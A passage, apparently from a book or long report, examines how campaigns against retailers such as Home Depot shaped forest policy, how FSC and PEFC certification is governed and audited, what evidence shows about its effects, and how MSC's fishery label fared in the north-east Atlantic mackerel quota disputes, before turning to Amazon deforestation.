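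EIA also explained how this could happen. A source at one panel maker told its investigators how the firm filled in the country of origin on American customs forms: "We put Congo. Always Congo." He admitted that he wasn't sure. If the mills do not know where their logs come from, a retailer that asks its suppliers will get a confident but worthless answer. A thin veneer also adds little to the total in a survey that measures wood by volume, and Africa accounted for just 0.03% of Home Depot's total. EIA is an adversary of the company and relies heavily on unnamed sources. Home Depot replied in May 2024 that it had received assurances that its Jeld-Wen doors contained no okoume and no uncertified Congo basin wood. EIA said this was encouraging if anyone could corroborate it.

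The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, argued in *Home Depot* (2022) that the company had not defined "endangered" in 23 years and that its policy did nothing for Canada's northern forests, where much of its wood grew. NRDC also described the policy as unchanged since 1999, which overlooks the Amazon and Congo rule. Shareholders were more receptive than in 1999. In May 2022, 64.7% of votes supported a proposal for a report on how the company could do more to end deforestation and the degradation of untouched forest, according to IR Impact's *Home Depot shareholders back deforestation and racial equity proposals* (2022). Lowe's had faced an identical proposal and avoided a vote by agreeing to write the report.

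Home Depot did not publish its own report until January 2024. It promised that by the end of fiscal 2026 its main wood-buying departments would take wood from ten more regions, including Borneo and the Brazilian Cerrado, only if it was certified or came from plantations. The company bought 17% of its wood from Canada, but it expressed confidence in Canadian forest management and set no new rule for wood from there. NRDC's *On Forests, Home Depot Fails to Meet the Moment* criticized "a North America-sized hole" in the policy. The criticism has some merit, since shareholders had asked about degradation as well as deforestation, and logging in Canada mainly causes degradation.

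Investor pressure has weakened since. Proposals asking Home Depot to disclose all its effects on nature won 17% of the vote in 2025 and, according to Green Century's *Investors ask Home Depot to disclose its impact on nature* (2026), 14.3% in 2026. These asked for more than the 2022 proposal did, so the fall does not prove that investors stopped caring about forests. The company surveyed its suppliers again in 2026 and found that 83% of its wood came from North America. Home Depot's *Living Our Values Report FY25* describes progress towards the ten-region target only as encouraging, and the deadline had not yet passed in October 2026. In September 2026, Home Depot announced a plan to help distribute five million tree seedlings by 2032, with partners including Weyerhaeuser, which took over MacMillan Bloedel (Home Depot, 2026).

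### The Great Bear Rainforest

After Clayoquot Sound, campaigners moved up the coast of British Columbia to a region of almost 16 million acres that they named the Great Bear Rainforest. The provincial government was hostile at first. According to The Tyee (2013), the premier, Glen Clark, called Tzeporah Berman, who had taken part in the Clayoquot blockades, an "enemy of the state". Berman later worked for Greenpeace in Europe, persuading executives to change what their companies bought, and she co-founded ForestEthics.

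Buyers were again easier to influence than the government, and this time they included the two American chains that campaigners had recently won over. Lowe's said it had encouraged industry and government to negotiate with environmental groups over British Columbia. Trillium says pressure from Home Depot and other companies helped bring about an agreement between loggers and environmentalists to protect nearly four million acres, about a quarter of the region.

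A logging company in British Columbia mostly cuts trees that it doesn't own. In a 1990 publication that Stefanick quotes, MacMillan Bloedel described the people of the province as the forest's owners and firms like itself as the managers. A company under pressure from its customers could stay out of a valley or leave more trees standing, but it couldn't stop the province from licensing another company to log there. Only the province could create a protected area, limit the total cut or impose rules on every licence holder, including those with no customers in Europe or America.

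The agreement of First Nations also mattered, and neither companies nor retailers could give it for them. First Nations had never settled their claims to much of this land, and the Meares Island injunction had shown that a court would stop logging because of such a claim. A deal without them could have been challenged in the same way. It would also have lacked the consent of people who lived there and did not necessarily want logging to end, as the Nuu-chah-nulth had made plain in 1993.

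The agreements came in stages, and governments took a larger part in each one. In 2001 companies, environmental groups, First Nations and the province agreed on a framework that suspended logging in many of the disputed valleys while they worked out a plan. In 2006 the province and First Nations announced land-use agreements that protected about a third of the region and set stricter rules for logging the rest. In 2016 the province passed a law under which 85% of the region's forest was off limits to industrial logging. For much of the 15 years between the framework and the law, protection depended on companies' restraint and interim orders.

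### Whether the campaigns moved the companies

Perhaps the companies would have changed anyway, because the wood was hard to sell or because a law was coming. Weak demand is a more plausible explanation for MacMillan Bloedel than for Home Depot. Coastal British Columbia sold a lot of timber to Japan, where demand slumped after the Asian financial crisis of 1997, and a company with unsold timber gives up less by logging more gently. Home Depot's sales, however, grew from about $30 billion a year when it made the promise to $45 billion in 2000.

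Trillium listed "very limited consumer demand" for certified wood among the obstacles to Home Depot's policy. The Global Nonviolent Action Database cites a survey which found that 75% of Americans would prefer environmentally friendly products, but only if they cost the same. If customers had wanted certified wood, Home Depot could have stocked it for profit without any protests, so weak demand makes the campaign a better explanation for the company's promise. Weak demand may also explain why FSC sales stayed at about 4% after the protests ended.

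Retailers could still have feared losing sales. When Greenpeace campaigned against Shell's plan to sink an oil storage platform in the Atlantic in 1995, sales at Shell's German petrol stations fell by 20% to 30%, according to Baron. Retailers would have known about the boycott from the newspapers.

Regulation was loosening when the first buyers cancelled, because the province's 1993 decision had opened most of Clayoquot Sound to loggers. British Columbia brought in a stricter forest practices code in 1995, and MacMillan Bloedel may have expected more regulation to follow. But the cancelled contracts had embarrassed the government as well as the company, so the campaign may have caused some of that regulation. In the United States, Congress did not extend the Lacey Act, a wildlife trafficking law, to most illegally cut foreign timber until 2008, and the act still does not stop shops from selling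 legally cut old growth.

The timing also suggests, though not conclusively, that the campaign influenced Home Depot. The company had already made at least one narrower promise by 1998. It made the larger one after ten months of protests, days before another national day of action. It may have chosen the date for other reasons, since it made the promise at a birthday party. A proper test would compare Home Depot with a similar chain that never felt threatened, but by early 2000 six of its competitors had made much the same promise, leaving hardly any large American chain for comparison.

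## Writing and auditing a forest label

Home Depot promised to avoid "endangered areas", which it never defined, and to prefer "certified" wood, which the Forest Stewardship Council had already defined. The council, founded in 1993, publishes rules for managing forests, has auditors check that they are followed, and licenses a label for the products.

### Who writes the rules

FSC belongs to its members, who number more than 1,200 in over 90 countries. Each joins an environmental, social or economic chamber. Every chamber gets a third of the votes, however many members it has, and those votes are split equally between members from the richer North and the poorer South. Timber companies therefore can't win a vote by signing up more timber companies.

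According to FSC US, any member can propose a motion if two others second it, and members vote at a General Assembly every three years. In theory a motion passes only if all three chambers agree. That stops companies from weakening the rules on their own, but it lets them block stricter ones. Earthsight's *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting* accuses companies of doing this at the assembly in Bali. Earthsight, an investigative campaign group, had demanded urgent reform in a 2021 open letter, so it was not a neutral observer. Before the 2025 assembly in Panama City, members debated 49 motions. They voted on 36 and passed 16, according to FSC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

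The rules start from ten principles, which cover matters such as obeying the law, workers' rights, indigenous peoples' rights and forests of high conservation value. Dozens of more detailed criteria sit under them. These have to suit both Swedish pine and Congolese rainforest, so they are still fairly general. One criterion asks a company to protect water resources, for example. A national standard then turns this into something an auditor can measure, such as the width of the strip of trees left beside a stream. More than two dozen countries had written one by 2015, as Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2015) note in *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?*

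Writing locally detailed rules takes a lot of work. FSC tested ways to protect large, nearly undisturbed forests in Brazil, Canada, Peru and the Republic of Congo. The pilots produced usable indicators, but national groups might have had to repeat the exercise for every such landscape in their country, and FSC's staff have proposed a different approach.

### Who pays the auditor

Accredited auditing firms, not FSC itself, inspect the forests. A forest company hires one of these firms, which visits before issuing a certificate and then once a year for the five years it is valid. When auditors find a fault, they issue a *corrective action request*, and a company that doesn't fix the fault promptly can lose its certificate.

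The company chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor that refuses a certificate gives up years of fees, which may go to a more lenient competitor. Auditors could lose their accreditation for passing bad forests, but only if Assurance Services International, which oversees them for FSC, discovers the problem. A scheme could remove much of this conflict of interest by collecting the fees centrally and assigning auditors itself, but companies could then no longer choose their auditor and might prefer a rival label.

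Blackman and colleagues summarise several studies of the corrections that auditors request. In one, auditors sent more than 1,000 requests to 35 Mexican forest operations, mostly about minor procedures and about social, economic and legal matters rather than changes in the forest. A study of 129 operations in 21 countries found instead that most requests required real changes on the ground, but the Rainforest Alliance, which published that study, was assessing its own certification programme. A third study, of 123 operations in Latin America and the Caribbean, found that auditors raised each problem less often when certificates came up for renewal. This may be because the forests had improved or because the auditors had grown used to their clients.

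Weak evidence from Mexico also suggests that managers time their clearing around audits. The estimated effect of certification on clearing was close to zero in most years, but it jumped in the fourth year after certification and dropped sharply in the fifth, just before the renewal audit. The researchers thought this hinted that managers were clearing early to look good at the audit, though none of the yearly estimates was statistically significant.

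### Following the wood to the shop

A door can be sold as certified only if every company that owns the wood along the way keeps a *chain of custody*, the records that trace a certified product from its source to the shop. At the end of 2025, 68,037 chain-of-custody certificates were in force. Auditors check each company's purchases of certified wood against its sales. They can see from a mill's own books that it bought 100 tonnes and sold 150, but an invented purchase is harder to catch because somebody has to compare the mill's invoices with the supplier's.

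FSC makes such comparisons when it investigates high-risk supply chains, and it still has a programme to keep Russian timber out of certified products. In 2025 it launched a tracking platform called FSC Trace. Members also voted to evaluate whether every certificate holder should have to use a digital system that tracks volumes, which FSC still did not require more than thirty years after its founding.

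Many labelled products contain some wood from uncertified forests. Paper mills and panel factories blend wood from many places and would struggle to keep it separate, so FSC has a "Mix" label that lets them combine certified wood with recycled material or *controlled wood*, which is uncertified but has to pass a shorter list of tests. Controlled wood must not come from illegal logging, for example, or from natural forest being converted to plantation. Under one version of the label, a mill that makes 30% of its purchases from certified forests and the rest from controlled sources can put the Mix label on 30% of its output. A particular sheet of paper with that label may contain no certified fibre, but certified forests still benefit because the mill has bought their wood.

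### Authority that comes from buyers

FSC can't fine companies or use the police to enforce its rules. In *Legitimacy and the Privatization of Environmental Governance* (2002), the political scientist Benjamin Cashore examined how such a body gets companies to obey it, and called the arrangement *non-state market-driven governance*. FSC gets its authority from companies along the supply chain, each of which decides whether its rules are worth following, whereas a forestry ministry gets its authority from the state. If a big retailer refuses uncertified planks, the sawmill needs a certificate to keep the order, and so does the forest that supplies the sawmill. If the retailer stops requiring certification, the sawmill and the forest lose that reason to follow FSC's rules, even if the rules stay the same.

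Cashore developed the idea with Graeme Auld and Deanna Newsom in a 2004 book, *Governing Through Markets*. In an article on the same subject, they describe the supply chain as an arena of political struggle, in which environmental groups create demand for certified wood as well as supporting existing demand. That fits Home Depot, whose customers had shown little interest in certified wood before the protests.

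In the theory, a company might accept private rules because it expects to gain from them, because it believes they are right, or because everyone in the trade follows them. A company that accepts them only for gain will switch to a cheaper label when that label satisfies the same customers.

Governments are more involved than the name suggests. *Hard Choices, Soft Law* gives them an indirect role, as the authority behind the existing laws that any private scheme operates under. Their role was direct in southern Mexico, where government agencies paid for and encouraged FSC certification because they lacked the staff to enforce their own forest rules. In the northern state of Durango, export markets drew forest communities to FSC, as the theory predicts. Some governments later passed laws against importing illegally cut timber.

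### The industry's own labels

The American Forest & Paper Association, the industry's trade body, launched the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) in the mid-1990s. European forest owners followed in 1999 with what is now the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC). PEFC mostly endorses national schemes, including SFI, instead of writing one global standard. These labels let landowners respond to customers who wanted certified wood without giving environmental groups a third of the votes.

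By December 2025 PEFC's schemes covered about 296 million hectares (the sum of the regional figures in PEFC (2025)), against 171 million for FSC, with some forests certified under both. But FSC had nearly five times as many chain-of-custody certificates, 68,037 to PEFC's 13,977. Certificates cover businesses of very different sizes, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that landowners have tended to prefer PEFC while the companies that buy and process wood have more often needed FSC.

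Competition seems to have made the two programmes more alike. SFI's members at first reported on their own compliance. Under pressure from campaigners and from buyers such as Home Depot, SFI added outside audits and a board separate from the trade association. FSC became easier to join when, in the late 1990s, it began to allow its label on products made only partly of certified wood. This helped it recruit paper companies that might otherwise have chosen another label. FSC might have had to make this change even without a rival, since a paper mill can't easily separate certified fibre from the rest.

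Campaigners therefore can't rely on a label's reputation from ten years ago. They can start by checking the voting rules, because a standard that the regulated companies can adopt without anyone else's votes will rarely require much of them. Then they can check whether the standard requires specific actions. An auditor can fail a company for breaking the rule "leave 30 metres of trees beside rivers", but a company can meet the rule "have a policy on rivers" just by writing a document. For PEFC, this means reading the national scheme, since the schemes differ.

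A scheme's audit reports, if it publishes them, are more revealing than its standard. If every large company in a country passed at the first attempt without changing anything in its forests, the standard required only what they were already doing. A campaigner should also find out the minimum requirements for wood sold under the label, and whether the scheme has ever expelled a company that was an important source of its income.

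The Sierra Club's *Forest Stewardship Council Certification* calls FSC "far from perfect" but the best system available, though the Sierra Club is an FSC member. Stricter rules may also have less effect in the forest than their wording suggests. A study of regulatory inspections in Sweden, which Blackman and colleagues cite, found that neither FSC nor PEFC certification reduced breaches of the rules protecting land of high conservation value.

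### Whether certified forests do better

Certified forests often look better than uncertified ones, but they may have looked better before anyone certified them. A company that already logs carefully can pass the audit cheaply, so it is more likely to apply. This *selection bias* makes a label look effective even if it changes nothing.

Suppose certified forests lost 2% of their trees in the five years before certification and 1% in the five years after, while uncertified forests lost 6% and then 5%. Both groups improved by one percentage point, so this comparison shows no effect from the label. Looking only at the later period would wrongly suggest that the label saved 4% of the forest. Comparing the changes is called *difference-in-differences*. Researchers often combine it with *matching*, which pairs each certified forest with uncertified ones of similar size, terrain and distance from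 a city.

The groups that brought FSC to Mexico deliberately began with forests that were already well managed. In Blackman and colleagues' data, certified operations averaged about 19,200 hectares and uncertified ones about 3,200. Communities owned 94% of the certified operations but only 39% of the uncertified ones.

Blackman and colleagues used satellite data to track clearing in 64 certified and 2,946 uncertified operations from 2001 to 2012. They compared each operation with itself over time, then repeated the analysis with matched operations and again with only those that held a certificate at some point. They found no evidence in any of the three analyses that certification reduced clearing. The main estimates were of 18–33% more clearing, but none was statistically distinguishable from zero. The published version, Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018), reports the same null result.

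That doesn't prove the effect was zero. These forests were losing only about 0.1% of their area a year, which left little clearing to prevent, and the margin of error in the main matched comparison is wide enough to include a cut in clearing of about a quarter. The satellite data also recorded only cleared land, not damage to standing forest, which FSC's rules would be most likely to reduce because they are largely about how to log. The certificates often didn't last, either. At least 100 Mexican operations had obtained one since 1996, but only 48 were active by 2015.

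The best-known favourable result on forest cover comes from Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo. In *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*, Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015) matched 67 villages that overlapped four certified logging concessions (areas where a company has the right to log) with 33 that overlapped uncertified ones. They estimated that certification reduced forest loss by 5 percentage points and the share of villages reporting air pollution by 31 points. It also increased the area of forest broken up by small gaps by about 4 square kilometres per village, which is what selective logging would do.

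The forest result is less certain than the pollution one. Its standard error is 2.9 points, so it passes only a lenient test of significance, and the 67 villages lie in just four concessions, so they are not 67 independent cases. The published formula also compares forest loss over six years before certification with loss over two years after it, without adjusting for the difference in length. A village that lost 2 points of cover every year would score 8 (12 minus 4), and one that lost 1 point a year would score 4. The first would seem to have improved more, although neither's rate of loss had changed. Miteva and colleagues do report that forest in the certified concessions recovered faster after 2006, but the 5-point figure is weak evidence on its own.

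The evidence on wildlife is more encouraging. *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC* (Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues, 2024) compared seven certified concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo with the nearest similar uncertified ones. The study's 474 automatic cameras took nearly 1.3 million photographs. Cameras in certified concessions recorded mammals 1.5 times as often as those in uncertified ones. For animals over 10 kilograms the ratio was between 2.5 and 3.5, depending on size, and there was no difference for smaller ones.

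Logging roads let hunters into remote forest, and hunters prefer large animals, so one would expect this pattern if certified companies were keeping hunters out. FSC-certified companies there close old roads, ban workers from transporting wild meat, supply other meat and pay for patrols. The field teams also found fewer cartridges, snares and hunting camps in the certified concessions.

But nobody had counted the animals before certification. The seven certified concessions belonged to only five companies, which may have controlled hunting even without certification, and another certified company refused to let the researchers in. A shop that wants timber from a forest with elephants in it can still use the label as a guide, even if certification isn't the reason the elephants are there. A campaigner, however, needs to know whether persuading another company to get certified would bring more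 elephants, which the camera data can't show.

The Mexican and African findings are compatible, since a company can stop hunters from using its roads without affecting how much forest farmers clear. The effect on clearing may also depend on how much clearing there is to prevent. FSC cites a study of private land in the Brazilian states of Pará and Rondônia which found that certification made deforestation less likely, and suggests that certification may work best where pressure on forests is high and government is weak. Certification may also take years to have an effect. In the Congo basin, the law requires logging companies to have forest management plans, and *Do forest concessions decrease deforestation* found that the lower deforestation linked to those plans took at least five years to appear. The main results from Kalimantan stop two years after certification, so they may miss a later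 effect.

### Where the certified forest is

FSC's certified area grew 7.4% in 2025, to 171.4 million hectares at the end of the year. It had been over 200 million in 2019, before FSC suspended its certificates in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. Only 13.5 million hectares of the 2025 total, or about 8%, was tropical forest. The rest was mainly temperate and boreal (northern conifer) forest. Similarly, 82% of PEFC's certified area is in North America and Europe.

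This result is awkward because campaigners had wanted a label largely because of tropical deforestation. Cashore's theory helps to explain it. Pressure from buyers reaches producers whose customers ask for the label. Complying also costs less where the law already requires much of what the standard does and officials enforce that law.

Country-level studies have reached different conclusions about whether certification leads to more forest. FSC's annual report highlights one by Boubacar and Sissoko, which used data on 70 countries from 2000 to 2021 and found that certification helped to maintain or increase forest cover, most strongly in lower-middle-income countries. *Does forest management certification halt forest loss at country level?* (2025) found no significant link between the share of forest certified and forest loss. National totals are an imprecise test because they can hide regional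 gains, and because countries with stable forests may find it easier to certify them. A timber label also gives no incentive to keep the forest to a rancher who clears it for pasture and never sells the wood.

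## Running a fisheries label that depends on governments

A logging company can meet the Forest Stewardship Council's rules by changing what it does in its own concession. A fishing fleet has less control because other fleets, often from other countries, catch the same fish. The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), which runs the best-known label for wild-caught fish, has twice had to take its label away from mackerel fleets over a problem only their governments could fix.

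### How the label began

In 1992 the cod fishery on Canada's Grand Banks collapsed, and 35,000 fishers and plant workers lost their jobs, according to MSC's own timeline. WWF wanted to use the influence of seafood buyers, and it had the new forest label as a model. It partnered with Unilever, then the world's largest consumer goods company. According to *The Marine Stewardship Council*, Greenpeace was pressing Unilever and others to stop selling products containing fish oil, because industrial boats in the North Sea were catching the sandeels that seals and seabirds eat. One group threatened the company while another offered it a partnership, much as in Baron's model of radicals and moderates.

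WWF and Unilever first met about the problem in 1995, signed a statement of intent in 1996 and launched the MSC in 1997. Supporters hoped it would influence ministers as well as fleets. An article in ICSF's *Focus* from the founding period predicted, "Where industry and the market lead, governments will likely follow."

### How a fishery passes

A "fishery" here means a particular fleet catching a particular stock, so several fleets can hold separate certificates for the same mackerel stock. The fleet hires an accredited certifier and usually starts with a confidential trial assessment. Certifiers advised 55% of the 447 fisheries that had applied for a trial not to go further, according to *Eco-Label Conveys Reliable Information on Fish Stock Health to Seafood Consumers* (Gutiérrez, Valencia and colleagues, 2012).

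The full assessment applies three principles. Enough fish must remain for the stock to stay productive, other species and habitats must remain healthy, and the fishery must obey the law and adapt when conditions change. The certifier scores the fishery on 28 performance indicators grouped under these principles. MSC describes 60 as the minimum acceptable score, 80 as global best practice and 100 as state of the art. To pass, a fishery needs at least 60 on every indicator and an average of at least 80 under each principle. For any indicator below 80, the fishery receives a *condition* requiring it to reach 80, typically within five years. The certifier checks progress every year.

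An invented herring fleet shows how the two pass marks interact. It has four indicators under each principle, to keep the sums short.

| Principle | Invented scores | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish stock | 95, 85, 85, 65 | 82.5 | Passes with one condition |
| Other species and habitats | 90, 85, 80, 75 | 82.5 | Passes with one condition |
| Management | 95, 85, 80, 80 | 85 | Passes |

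The fleet gets its label, with two conditions. If the 65 had been a 55, the average for the fish stock would still have been exactly 80, but the fleet would have failed because one score was under 60. If all four stock scores had been 75, it would have failed because their average was too low, and its good scores for management could not have made up for that.

Shoppers therefore see the label on fish from a fleet that has not yet fixed a known fault, but the fleet could lose the label if it never does. Suppose the score of 65 was for the rule that cuts catches when the stock shrinks. Governments make that rule, so the fleet has five years to persuade its own government to adopt one and, if the herring swim through other countries' waters, those governments too.

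### Objecting to a certificate

Anyone who took part in an assessment can object to the result. In 2024, an objection went straight to an independent adjudicator, a legal expert who decided whether it had a reasonable chance of success, encouraged the two sides to settle and held a hearing if they didn't (MSC, *At least one notice of objection has been received*, 2024). Since February 2025, Assurance Services International, which also oversees FSC's auditors, has reviewed objections first. In most cases it investigates whether the certifier followed the procedures, and the certifier must make any corrections before issuing a certificate (MSC, 2025).

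The objection process checks whether the certifier made a material error in procedure, scoring or setting conditions, according to the MSC form used in the *Alaska Salmon Fishery MSC Notice of Objection*. It doesn't reassess the fishery. Under the revised rules in MSC's *Objections process changes*, a group that thinks the standard itself is too weak has to raise that with MSC separately.

Objecting also used to cost as much as £15,000, until MSC cut the maximum fee to £5,000 in August 2010, according to Jacquet, Pauly and colleagues (2010) in *Seafood Stewardship in Crisis*. They complained that certifiers have the same conflict of interest as forest auditors.

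Objections to certifying a fishery have rarely succeeded. *A review of formal objections to Marine Stewardship Council fisheries certifications* (Christian, Ainley and colleagues, 2013) counted 19 objections, of which one stopped a certificate. The successful objection concerned Faroese mackerel, and the fisheries that drew objections supplied 35% of MSC-certified seafood by weight, according to WholeFoods Magazine. A later paper counts 32 objections and two successes over much the same period, so about one in 20 succeeded by either count.

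Christian and colleagues concluded that the principles were "too lenient and discretionary". Several of these researchers worked for groups that campaign on fishing, including Greenpeace and Oceana. The success rate of objections is weak evidence for their view, since it would be just as low if certifiers rarely made mistakes. It also leaves out objections that only added a condition to the certificate. But it does show that an objection is a poor way to block a fishery.

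### Whether the label picks out healthy stocks

Gutiérrez and colleagues compared 45 certified fish stocks with 179 uncertified ones. They found that 74% of certified stocks were above the size that can sustain the largest catch indefinitely, compared with 44% of uncertified ones. Among certified stocks, 9% were both below that size and fished too hard to recover properly, compared with 28% of uncertified ones. Over ten years, certified stocks grew by 46% on average and uncertified ones by 9%.

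So the certified stocks were healthier, but selection bias is a problem here too. The two groups diverged in the 1980s and MSC certified nothing until 1999, so the certified fisheries were probably well managed already, as Gutiérrez and colleagues acknowledge. They had more than five years of post-certification data for only ten stocks, seven of which had grown. Six of the authors worked for MSC. They declared this when they submitted the paper, but the journal left it out by mistake and didn't publish the full statement until a 2019 correction by Gutiérrez and colleagues.

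Froese and Proelss reached a much worse figure, claiming that 31% of the stocks behind the label were overfished and that fleets were still overfishing them. Agnew, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2013), in *Rebuttal to Froese and Proelss*, replied that this figure rested on an unusual definition of "overfished" and unrealistic targets for stock size. Much of the dispute is therefore about how small a stock must be to count as overfished.

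*Small is beautiful, but large is certified* (Le Manach, Jacquet and colleagues, 2020) compared the fishing shown in 399 photographs from MSC's reports and Facebook page with the fisheries MSC certified. Boats under 12 metres that didn't tow their gear appeared in 49% of the photographs but landed only 7% of the certified catch, down from almost 70% in late 2000.

MSC complained, and in 2021 the journal published a correction by Le Manach and colleagues. It declared several authors' ties to BLOOM, a group that has criticised MSC, and marked the paper's suggestions about MSC's motives as opinion. It did not change the numbers. They don't prove that the certified fishing is bad, since small boats can overfish too. But MSC wants a third of the world's catch in its programme by 2030, and it will get there much faster by certifying trawlers than by certifying small boats.

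Certificates also lapse fairly often. At the end of 2017, 210 fisheries were certified and another 76 had lost or given up their certificates, so more than a quarter of those that had ever passed were no longer certified. Researchers still disagree about when fisheries leave and why. In *Corrected numbers and assumptions for understanding MSC certified fishery withdrawals*, Lees, Longo and colleagues argue that flawed methods biased the estimates in a 2022 paper that attributed withdrawals to high initial costs or poor trial assessments.

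### The mackerel and herring suspensions

In Gutiérrez and colleagues' data, the north-east Atlantic mackerel stock was 37% above its target size in 2010, but fleets were catching it at a rate 27% above the sustainable one. The mackerel certificates were already suspended by the time the paper came out.

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), a scientific body, advises each year on how much mackerel all countries together can safely catch. The governments whose waters the fish pass through then have to divide that total. Since 2010 their quotas have added up to more than the advised amount, according to Baird Maritime's *North-East Atlantic coastal states reach agreement on mackerel, blue whiting and herring*. In July 2010 the certified fleets learned that they would lose the label unless the whole catch, including that of countries outside the scheme, came back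 under an international agreement by the end of 2011. Although most of the increase had come from those outside countries, certifiers suspended all seven certified mackerel fisheries in March 2012 (MSC's *Mackerel certificates suspended by Certifiers*).

The fleets later got their certificates back, and Icelandic and Faroese fleets joined them. In September 2018, ICES estimated that the stock had fallen below 2.75 million tonnes, the level at which managers are supposed to act, and advised a 68% cut in catches. Certifiers suspended every north-east Atlantic mackerel certificate on 2 March 2019.

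ICES soon revised its model and raised its estimate of the stock from 2.35 million tonnes to 4.19 million, well above the danger level. The industry expected to get the label back, but several teams of auditors refused to restore it. MSC explained that the governments still had no agreement on quotas and no long-term plan, and that catches kept exceeding the advised level.

Certificates for Atlanto-Scandian herring and blue whiting were also suspended. In 2015 certifiers set a condition that the countries involved agree by 2020 on how to share the catch. They didn't, and the suspension took effect on 30 December 2020. The herring fleets landed 600,000 to 700,000 tonnes a year, about half of all MSC-certified herring (MSC's *Atlanto-Scandian herring and blue whiting fisheries to be suspended*). In 2019 they and the other fleets together caught 32% more than ICES advised. MSC's director for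 northern Europe said of individual fisheries that "ultimately, they cannot do it alone".

Simple arithmetic supports her point. Suppose scientists advise a catch of 100,000 tonnes, but the fleets take 132,000, and one fleet takes a tenth of that total. If that fleet stayed in port all year, its owners would lose all their income from the stock, and the total catch would still be 118,800 tonnes, 19% above the advised level.

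These suspensions count in MSC's favour on one point, because independent certifiers took the label off some of Europe's largest fisheries even though MSC had a financial reason to want certified fish on sale. Companies that paid to use the label provided about 80% of its income in 2019.

### The quota dispute in 2026

The governments have often agreed on the total catch but not on how to share it. In October 2024 they set a total for 2025 that followed the advice, but each could still decide its own share. Britain, Norway and the Faroe Islands had made a separate mackerel deal that year, which the European Union did not join. EU-chaired talks on 5 and 6 March 2026 made no progress, according to The Brussels Times' *North Atlantic mackerel talks stall as overfishing fears clash with diplomacy*.

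Russia then set itself a mackerel quota of 67,548 tonnes for 2026, which the European Commission put at 22.5% of the total allowable catch. That implies an official limit of about 300,000 tonnes, far above the roughly 174,000 tonnes ICES had advised. The other members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), the treaty body for these waters, capped Russia's mackerel catch in international waters at 1,495 tonnes from 28 August. They banned their own vessels from refuelling boats above the cap or taking fish from them at sea. The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* reports that the EU had begun enforcing the limit in July and turned some vessels away from its ports. Refusing port access can put pressure on fleets that don't want a label, which a certifier can't do by withdrawing one.

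The mackerel stock has improved a little. On 30 September 2026 ICES more than doubled its catch advice, to about 352,000 tonnes for 2027, because the spawning stock had risen above the precautionary limit (Jonassen, 2026, in *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles*). The same day, MSC's *Makrele, Altanto-Skandischer Hering und Blauer Wittling unter doppeltem Druck* (2026) reported that mackerel catches over the previous ten years had averaged 32% above the advice, and that the excess for mackerel, herring and blue whiting together came to 7.2 million tonnes. Herring catches had recently moved closer to the advice, but the herring fisheries had not regained their certificates.

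At later talks in London, the governments as usual accepted the ICES totals for all three stocks and put off the question of shares. According to Fishnews' *НЕАФК дала рекомендации по промыслу на 2027 год*, NEAFC adopted the mackerel total by majority vote, with Russia voting against, and set aside 1,765 tonnes for Russia, with penalties for exceeding that amount. A higher total makes each country's share easier to accept, but the shares can still add up to more than 100%.

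### What a campaigner can ask of a label

The prediction that governments would follow the market has failed so far for mackerel, more than 14 years after the first suspension. A minister who accepts a smaller quota hurts his own fleet immediately, and the fleet regains the label only if every other government also limits its catch. The suspension affects fleets equally, whether or not their governments showed restraint. A fleet without a certificate can still sell its mackerel to buyers who don't require the label.

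A label is more likely to succeed where one government can do what the condition requires. New Zealand's hoki fleets had only one government to persuade. The stocks were below target when they were certified under a rebuilding plan, and by 2012 they had grown by 300%, though Gutiérrez and colleagues don't claim that certification caused the recovery.

For a shared stock, the label is mainly useful for drawing businesses into public politics. The suspensions gave buyers a specific demand to put to ministers. The North Atlantic Pelagic Advocacy Group, which represents 58 companies, has called on all seven parties, including Russia, to sign a full agreement on shares, Fishnews reports. *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* (Strong, 2026) reports that British fishers and processors also want a wider agreement. European supermarkets called for a lasting solution in October, though *Retailers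 Warn Europe's Fishing Industry to Stop Overfishing* (Sturgeon, 2026) describes their call as a warning to the industry. Such a warning won't settle the shares unless the industry takes it to ministers. A campaigner with a supermarket's support would do better to have the company write to the fisheries minister before the autumn talks and name the share it wants the government to accept.

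## Working out what cut Amazon deforestation between 2004 and 2012

Between 2004 and 2012, the area of the Brazilian Amazon cleared each year fell by more than four fifths. A single national government had authority over the forest, whereas settling the mackerel quotas would take an agreement between several governments. During the same years, soy traders and meatpackers promised to stop buying from newly cleared land. Supporters of campaigning for laws and supporters of campaigning against companies could therefore both claim credit for the fall, and researchers have spent more than a decade trying to separate the causes.

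Brazil's space agency, INPE, uses satellite images to measure clearing once a year in a survey called PRODES. Each year's figure covers August to the following July, so the 2006 figure covers August 2005 through July 2006.

| Year to July | Forest cleared (km²) | Change | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 27,772 | | Federal action plan (March) |
| 2005 | 19,014 | −32% | Satellite alerts on trial; soy price falls |
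| 2006 | 14,286 | −25% | Satellite alerts in full use |
| 2007 | 11,651 | −18% | Soy Moratorium |
| 2008 | 12,911 | +11% | Municipality blacklist, credit rule, sanctions decree |
| 2009 | 7,464 | −42% | First full year of the 2008 measures |
| 2010 | 7,000 | −6% | Cattle agreements |
| 2011 | 6,418 | −8% | Alerts become daily |
| 2012 | 4,571 | −29% | |

INPE first put the 2012 figure at 4,656 km², and Instituto Humanitas Unisinos (2014) reports the later revision to the lower number. Almost half the fall took place in Mato Grosso, the main soy-growing state, where annual clearing dropped from 11,814 km² to 777 km².

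PRODES counts only land that has lost all or nearly all of its trees. INPE now maps clearings down to one hectare, but counts only those above 6.25 hectares so that the series stays comparable back to 1988 (INPE 2025). Some of the fall may therefore reflect people clearing smaller plots, but this is unlikely to explain much of a 23,000 km² drop in annual deforestation.

### What the government did

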